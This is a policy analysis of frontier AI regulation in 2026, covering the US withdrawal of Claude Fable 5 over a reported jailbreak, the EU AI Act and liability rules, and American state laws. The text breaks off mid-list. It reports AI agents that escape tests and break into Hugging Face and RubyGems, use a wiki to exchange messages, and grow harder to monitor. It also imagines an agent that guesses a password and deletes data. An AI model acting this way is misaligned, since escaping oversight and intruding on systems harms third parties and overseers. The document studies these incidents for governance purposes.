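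AISI had just warned Burnham in a letter that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, although the institute remained highly uncertain about this. Current safety methods have "significant limitations", and nobody has reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham also told the MPs that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

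He set out four principles, which Byrne (2026) published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and intervene. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, perhaps while working inside the companies. Governments should seek the greatest benefit from AI while keeping powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

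Byrne welcomed the principles and said they echoed much of his committee's report. The two are closest on incident reporting and independent checks. Byrne also told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe, which is a reason to doubt that companies would willingly accept independent checks.

The principle of control could support a power to halt a model, but Burnham did not specify who would hold that power or when they could use it. None of the four principles mentions liability. Burnham presented them as the start of an international conversation, which Britain plans to lead when it takes over the presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027.

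## The forced withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop giving foreigners access to it and to Claude Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards that selected partners used for cyber defence. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that night. Mythos 5 returned for a limited group after 26 June. The department lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) states that the American government had never before explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

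### From a phone call to a shutdown

Relations between Anthropic and the security agencies were already strained. That spring, the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos. Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

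During a call about another matter on Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned to White House officials that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak in Fable 5. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Jassy told Bessent that he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' frontier models. Amazon had already told Anthropic, in which it had invested at least 13 billion dollars, about the jailbreak. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

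Accounts of Friday differ. One official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused.

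After a request had failed, Anthropic received a legal order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Users had lost access to the model by about 10 p.m.

### Why an order about foreigners affected everyone

Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any country or "foreign person", according to the text of his letter in NewsTimes' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). A foreign person is anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Under the deemed-export rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Anthropic therefore needed a licence to provide either model to a German student in Ohio as well as to a customer in Berlin.

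Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the student would still have had access. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties, so the company cut off American customers as well. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and used export law because it was the tool they had. This is plausible, since they had asked for a complete withdrawal earlier that day.

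The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have helped fix the problem. Britain's AISI lost access while it was evaluating the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

### What the Amazon report established

Anthropic accepts that Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The dispute is over how much this would help an attacker.

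Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. If those tests are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did not deny attackers any of the reported capabilities, because they could have used another model.

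Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion and chose the tests, but it had outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, had read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter backing Anthropic, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

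The government's case was stronger if it rested on the abilities of the model underneath the safeguards. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because none surpassed Mythos's level of ability. A gap in Fable 5's safeguards could therefore matter more than the same gap in a weaker model's, but only if it gave users access to those greater abilities. Anthropic says the reported technique did not give users that access.

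Officials also wanted the model withheld until the government had strengthened its own defences, which one official said could happen within weeks. That reason would apply to any model with such abilities, whether or not anyone had found a jailbreak, and officials could have raised it before 9 June. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the planned release several times and that the government had not objected.

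### Thousands of hours of testing before release

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the American government, Britain's AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards before its release, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release. Amazon reported a jailbreak two days after the launch.

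More testing might have uncovered this technique, but would not have settled how to respond to it. Anthropic had said at launch that people would probably find narrow jailbreaks, which unlock only a specific behaviour, and that no developer could yet prevent them all. Withdrawing models over any bypass would probably leave no frontier model on sale, whereas a rule limited to universal jailbreaks would have left Fable 5 available. The company and the government had not publicly agreed on a threshold between these two.

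The testing scheme in Executive Order 14409 might have provided one, at least for hacking, but the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that the scheme was not yet in place.

### Whether using a model over the internet is an export

The order was an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, can use such a letter to tell a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally involves. BIS had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

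Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the power to impose interim controls before.

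The order covered far more people than the military intelligence rule is meant to stop. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials some factual basis for concern, but finds no precedent for using that rule to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

It is also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. Sending the weights abroad would be the clearest case of an export, but people who use a model over the internet never receive the weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of software as outside export controls if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not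 cover it.

The government could answer that a model's replies give away some of the technology behind it, because a rival can collect many replies and train its own model on them, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The regulations do not treat handing over object code as a release of the source code, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

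Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, so a reply that helped someone build a cyberweapon might count as technology. To justify blocking the whole model on that basis, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop such replies. Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and never identified the controlled items they might help someone develop.

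Rozenshtein considered the legal basis plausible overall, but Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that it was "on very shaky legal ground". Part of the doubt concerns free speech, because American courts have treated published computer code as protected expression.

### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, challenged the order in a federal court in Washington on 23 June. It had built its product on Anthropic's models, and its development team included Canadians working from Canada. Legion called the harm to its business "existential" and asked the court to set the order aside. It argued, among other things, that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026).

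Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as its law firm reported in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The court therefore never decided whether using a model over the internet is an export. A dispute over another order could also end without a ruling, because a developer losing customers every day has good reason to negotiate instead of waiting for a judgment.

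The Bureau of Industry and Security has since extended its rules on remote access for advanced chips and servers, but its 16 November announcement in *News and Updates* does not mention access to models.

### The terms on which the models returned

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 stayed blocked, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies were on the list.

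For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. The company says the classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8.

If the classifier blocked exactly 99 percent of independent attempts, an attacker who made 100 would have about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through. Anthropic says the answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. It also keeps customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse.

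The new classifier refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's safeguards to block many requests that were probably innocent, so that a small failure would not expose anything dangerous. It believes the Amazon technique bypassed only this safety margin. If so, programmers now face more refusals in order to prevent something that weaker models can already do.

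According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong, it is harder to see why Fable 5 had to stay offline until Anthropic improved them.

Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- To give officials earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and provide staff to help with the tests.
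- To tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards for independent testing.
- To set aside staff and computing power for joint research on AI security.
- To work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary common standard for security and testing.

Early access alone would probably not have prevented the June dispute, since the government had already tested Fable 5's safeguards. The promise to share information quickly could make more of a difference. Amazon told both Anthropic and the White House about the jailbreak, and if Anthropic had quickly reported its own test results, officials would at least have had a second assessment before they set a deadline.

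In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick summarised Anthropic's promises more briefly and reserved the right to restore the controls if the company broke them or circumstances changed. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that he gave no criteria for restoring the controls and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Spencer Fane had represented Legion, so it was not neutral, but the criticism is fair. Anthropic calls its promises voluntary, but it now risks another shutdown if it breaks them.

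### A proposed scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic is drafting a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The first version has four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even an expert's work |
| Breadth | It works only for narrow tasks | It works for many kinds of attack |
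| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already widely known online |

Anthropic would start adding temporary protections as soon as it had confirmed that a jailbreak was among the most severe, such as one that criminals were already using to disable power grids. Based on the company's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would score low for capability gain, no matter how easy it was to use.

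A shared scale would have made the June dispute more precise. But the two sides disagreed about capability gain itself, and a developer that scores its own model has a reason to score it low. Officials would need their own tests to challenge that score. The proposal also does not specify a score at which the government could order a withdrawal.

Capability gain depends on what other tools can do, so it is useful for deciding whether to withdraw one model. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, a withdrawal achieves little. But the measure could mislead a government about the total danger. Once a dangerous ability is widely available, a jailbreak that unlocks it in one more model will score low, even though the public is less safe than before the ability spread.

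### The case for the power and the case against this use

Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models. Days before the order, Amodei argued in an essay that it should have this power when an outside assessment finds unacceptable risks, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Transformer agrees that companies should not decide alone which risks society must bear. If Amazon had found a universal jailbreak that unlocked the model's full hacking abilities, officials would have needed to act within hours, and a lawsuit for damages would have come too late.

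The objections concern how officials used the power. Four House members, two from each party, raised many of them in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked Lutnick whether other public models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem, what would persuade him to lift the order, and who would decide. They also asked whether the department had followed the consultation process in the Export Control Reform Act.

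Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, answered some of these points at a House hearing in July. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and referred questions about the analysis to CAISI, S&P Global (2026) reported. He confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and said the law did not require them to. An emergency may justify skipping such a review on the first day, but the controls lasted 18 days.

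The lack of a published standard also makes it hard to tell whether hostility to Anthropic influenced the decision. The company was fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. But the warning came from one of Anthropic's largest investors, and two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to limit its own release. Officials were probably alarmed about hacking, but bad relations may have made them quicker to act and less willing to accept Anthropic's explanation.

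Rozenshtein wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process for any future use of the power. The Center for American Progress would also consider letting Congress overturn an order. Kessler was less keen on new rules and said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He told the committee that developers now knew BIS had ways to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the voluntary process in the June executive order.

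## The European Union's AI Act and Product Liability Directive

The Commerce Department had to adapt export law to withdraw Fable 5, but European officials have a law written for the purpose. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, sets duties for developers before release, lets officials intervene during deployment and provides for fines. A separate law, the revised Product Liability Directive, covers compensation for victims and applies from 9 December 2026.

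Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The changes include later deadlines for high-risk systems, new bans and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and supervises general-purpose models. Its powers to enforce the Act against developers of these models took effect on 2 August 2026, as originally planned.

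### Duties before release, but no approval

The strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control as examples. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in *Certified Safe*. The Commission can also designate a model below the Act's threshold as having systemic risk, based on factors such as its number of users, autonomy and access to tools.

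A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Since developers plan large training runs in advance, the notice may arrive before the model is finished. The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission disagrees, the developer must test the model, including with deliberate attacks, and assess and reduce the risks. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

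The AI Act does not require a developer to get the Commission's permission or wait for a set period before releasing a model, although some developers have delayed European launches and complained about compliance costs. The American drug law that followed the sulfanilamide deaths gave officials 60 days to object. Under the AI Act, officials who find a developer's tests inadequate may have to act against a model that people already use.

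The Act doesn't specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which outside experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in some of the detail. Developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among those that have signed, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* A developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission in another adequate way that it meets its duties.

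A signatory first writes down which risks it will accept and how it will measure them. Before release, it compares the model's test results with those limits and sends the AI Office a report explaining why the risk is acceptable. This is a stronger check than a voluntary safety plan because the AI Office can demand the evidence and fine a developer for misleading answers, but the developer still sets the limits.

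In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that developers also decide when a test is conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these decisions. Two developers might both conclude that their models give little help with biological weapons, one after 20 hours of testing by students and the other after 500 hours of testing by biologists. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of such choices, which would let outsiders see these differences without requiring every developer to make the same choices.

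### Why a hiring tool faces a more formal check

High-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, must pass a conformity assessment before sale. This is a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight.

| | General-purpose model with systemic risk | High-risk AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Why the rules apply | The model's computing power or abilities | The use for which the provider intends the system |
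| What must happen before release | Notice to the Commission, tests and risk reduction | A conformity assessment and a signed declaration that the system complies |
| Who judges the evidence first | The developer | The provider, or an outside body for some products |
| When the rules apply | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | From December 2027 for most listed uses and 2028 for AI built into regulated products |

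The provider of a hiring tool can carry out the assessment itself. AI in many medical devices needs a certificate from a notified body, an outside organisation that a government has authorised to check products. The notified body must examine the system and can refuse the certificate. This comes close to pre-market approval, although the notified body is often a private company.

Requirements are much easier to write for a tool with one purpose, which may explain why the Act calls for a formal assessment of a hiring tool but not of a model that could help an attacker.

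The 2026 amendments set one condition on release that affects many general-purpose products. A provider may not offer a system that foreseeably produces realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless it has reasonable safeguards against this. The provider also makes the first judgement here, and officials can challenge it after launch.

### How officials can restrict or withdraw a model

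The AI Office can now demand documents from a developer. If the documents don't show whether the developer is complying, or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. The developer must provide access, which can include the source code. Before August 2026, access depended on the developer's consent. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic had declined to meet members of the European Parliament about Mythos, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

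If an evaluation raises serious and well-founded concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Act describes these measures as requests, but a developer that ignores one can be fined. Except in an emergency, the Commission must give the developer at least ten working days to respond before acting. It must also state its reasons, and the developer can challenge the decision in court.

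Anthropic had none of these protections in writing when the Commerce Department acted in June. The European rules are less precise about the evidence needed for a withdrawal, which the Act allows where "necessary and appropriate". A withdrawal would also cover only the EU, just as a British order would cover only the UK.

Developers of models released before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes. This exception matters less as newer models replace the old ones.

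### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office unit that enforces these rules had 36 people when its powers began, according to The Next Web. It already had several incidents to examine. In July, OpenAI agents had escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broken into part of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. Google later disclosed that one of its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

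On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Soares says the requests focused on security, independent testing and monitoring after release. On 11 September Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

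In October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The office had asked both companies for information after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). In November the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

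Uuk's newsletter of 24 November still described the Commission as gathering information. An office with few staff has good reason to establish the facts first, but requesting information does not make a dangerous model safer. In an open letter, three European research and advocacy groups asked EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, where needed, fines or removal from the market. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers say about themselves, and called for the EU to build the capacity to check those claims. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

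These incidents happened during tests, so they also exposed a legal dispute over how the Act applies to unreleased models. The Commission told Soares that a developer's duties last from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. But IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models that companies use only for research, development or prototyping before they put them on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before release.

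The Commission's position is strongest when the developer later releases the same model in Europe, because testing before release is one of the developer's duties, and weakest when the developer never sells the model there. In either case, a model that escapes from a test can damage a European company's systems.

### What counts as a serious incident

A developer must report a serious incident to the AI Office "without undue delay". Under the definition that DLA Piper (2025) sets out, an incident is serious if it leads directly or indirectly to one of these outcomes:

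- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations meant to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

DLA Piper notes that many of these terms are undefined or vague. A break-in that exposes a dangerous ability but causes little damage may fall outside all of them. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but future incidents may not be.

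In May 2026, OpenAI agents got into RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages. The site stopped new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI said its agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet for harmless tasks. It reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office but filed no formal report on RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Independent researchers made the RubyGems incident public.

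Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported a third incident, in which its agents took over a little-used German wiki to exchange messages. Hennis (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Commission had confirmed receiving a report, but Euractiv wrote ten days later that OpenAI had not filed one. Euractiv is probably the better source, since it was in direct contact with the Commission. Outsiders could not tell from the Act alone whether OpenAI had to report the incident.

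The Code of Practice covers more than the Act's definition, which does not mention serious cybersecurity breaches. It gives signatories five days to report such a breach, two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for the remaining kinds of harm. The code also tells signatories to consider near misses when they reassess risks, as Hennis points out, and states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

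A developer can take account of a near miss internally without telling the regulator or other developers. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends compulsory reporting of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use, with independent investigations of the most serious. Such a rule could produce many trivial reports, so regulators would need to define a near miss narrowly, for instance as an agent entering someone else's computer system without authorisation.

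### Fines of up to 3 percent of turnover

The Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the maximum is 600 million. The 15 million figure sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover below 500 million. The Commission can also fine a developer solely for refusing to answer a request for information (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

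*EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that draft rules would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart the five years, up to a total of ten. A developer that broke the rules in March 2027 could face a fine as late as March 2037. This would give the small AI Office more time to investigate but leave companies uncertain for longer.

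### Compensation for defective software

Europe's 1985 product liability law made manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, but lawyers disagreed about whether it covered software sold without a physical object. The revised directive settles this by defining software, including AI systems, as a product, whether customers download it or use it over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A university's open-weight model might qualify, but a company that publishes weights to attract paying customers would have a weaker claim to the exemption.

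The new rules apply only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 law still covers earlier ones. A substantial modification can make an older product count as new, so courts may have to decide whether an update like OpenAI's August replacement of GPT-5.6 Sol is substantial enough.

Under the revised Product Liability Directive, people can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. They do not have to be customers of the company they sue. Businesses cannot claim, and people cannot claim for property or data used only for professional purposes. The old law let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products at 70 million euros or more, but the revised directive removes that option.

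The claimant still has to prove that the product was defective, that there was damage and that the defect caused it. This would be difficult with an AI model if the developer held all the records, so the directive makes it easier. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose necessary evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

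Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can try to disprove any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence may be hard to use for jailbreaks, since developers openly expect people to find some.

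Regulators' work before and during deployment could help a claimant. A court deciding whether a model was defective can consider an official recall. It is less clear whether the AI Act's duties on systemic risk count as mandatory safety rules whose breach leads a court to presume a defect, because those duties concern large-scale harm and a claimant may have suffered a small, individual loss.

The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault, which national laws govern. These can include claims by businesses and claims for financial losses that the product liability rules leave out. The proposal would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a company's breach of duty had caused the AI's behaviour. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

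In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped lead negotiations on the AI Act. One difficulty is how to divide responsibility among the companies that build, adapt and use a model. The withdrawn proposal would have solved only part of this, because its power to order disclosure applied only to high-risk systems and so would often not have helped someone suing over a general-purpose model.

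### One incident from release to court

Suppose an American developer with a turnover of 20 billion euros releases a new model and its own agent software in Europe in February 2027. It has signed the Code of Practice, notified the Commission, tested the model and submitted its report. The launch goes ahead before the AI Office has finished reading the report.

In April a Dutch company tells the agent to move files between two online accounts. The agent gets stuck, guesses the password to a Belgian photo-storage company's server and deletes the albums of 50,000 people. Recovering the photos costs each person 200 euros, or 10 million in total, and the storage company loses 30 million euros in business.

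The system could fail immediately if nobody identified the model. The storage company's records might show only an intruder using a rented server. For this reason, GovAI recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions. If the developer found the incident in its own records, it would then have to decide whether to report the incident.

Nobody died, and a photo archive is unlikely to be critical infrastructure. The AI Office could argue that the lost albums were serious harm to property, or that the loss of personal data broke EU privacy law, but the developer could dispute both. Because the developer signed the code, it would also have to consider the five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. A developer that hadn't signed would have more discretion over whether to report. If the agent had instead disabled a hospital's computers and a patient had died, the duty to report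 would be much clearer.

After receiving a report, the AI Office could demand the agent's records, test whether the model often guesses passwords, and require the developer to block this behaviour or restrict the agent. How quickly it acted would depend on its staff and the developer's cooperation. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, warned in Soares' article that a company can respond by shutting down one model and using another. The AI Office would then have to check whether the replacement had the same fault.

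The Commission could fine the developer up to 600 million euros, but only if the developer had broken a duty. If it had tested properly, reported on time and cooperated, the Commission might have no reason to fine it. Any fine would go to public funds, not to the people who lost their photos.

Those people could sue the developer under the Product Liability Directive without showing that it was careless. They could ask the court for the agent's records and argue that an agent that guesses passwords is obviously malfunctioning. Few people would go to court over 200 euros, so compensation would probably depend on a consumer organisation bringing a joint claim. The storage company could not use the directive to recover its 30 million euros and would have to prove fault under national law.

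The victims could be worse off if the same agent had escaped from a test in January, before the launch. The developer could dispute whether the AI Act applied and argue that it had not yet put a product on the market. Gori told Soares that a manufacturer can also argue that a product left its control against its will. He asked whether an AI company should only have to say that it did not want an escape, or whether someone should examine what it did to prevent one.

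## State laws in America and the bills before Congress

Congress has passed no law on frontier models, so the first American laws regulating their developers came from the states. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) of a federal bill lists with the other two.

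SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold *Certified Safe* proposed for licensing. When such a developer releases a new or substantially changed model, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework explaining how they measure and reduce catastrophic risk, and their release reports must summarise their risk assessments and any part outsiders played in them. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident.

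California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident threatens someone's life or could cause serious injury, they must tell an authority within 24 hours. New York's law is similar but has a shorter reporting deadline and higher penalties for repeat offenders. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

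| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the most duties | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations and 500 million dollars in annual revenue | The same |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 1 million dollars per violation | 1 million dollars for the first violation, 3 million for later ones |
| Power to block or withdraw a model | None | None |

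A developer that wrote a lenient framework and followed it would face little risk under either law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* nevertheless describes published frameworks as an emerging consensus. At the time, the federal government opposed state regulation of frontier AI because it feared that such regulation would slow development.

### What California gave up after 2024

California's legislature had passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to assess a model's risks and add reasonable safeguards before release, to have outside auditors check their work, and to be able to shut a model down completely. It would also have banned the release or use of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and created a state Board of Frontier Models, according to *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025).

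Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected to rules based on a model's size, since a smaller model might be just as dangerous. He then convened a group of experts, and Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, rebuilt his next bill, SB 53, around their recommendations, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. SB 53 kept the published safety plans and protection for whistleblowers but dropped the ban on dangerous releases, the compulsory audits, the shutdown requirement and the new board.

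The experts' principle was "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to carrying out SB 53, describes the dilemma behind it. A government that regulates AI too early may be stuck with rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions and requires them to disclose evidence that later laws can use.

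According to the guide, after ten months of the law California still needs better ways to evaluate models, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that automates AI research. The first two are large gaps because SB 53 was meant mainly to produce evidence. Kwon and Casper also find that the law provides for no independent verification, so California has so far trusted developers more than it has checked them.

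### Whether SB 53 caught the escapes of 2026

The containment failures of mid-2026, including the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, were an early test of the reporting duty. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models were involved, are based in San Francisco.

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

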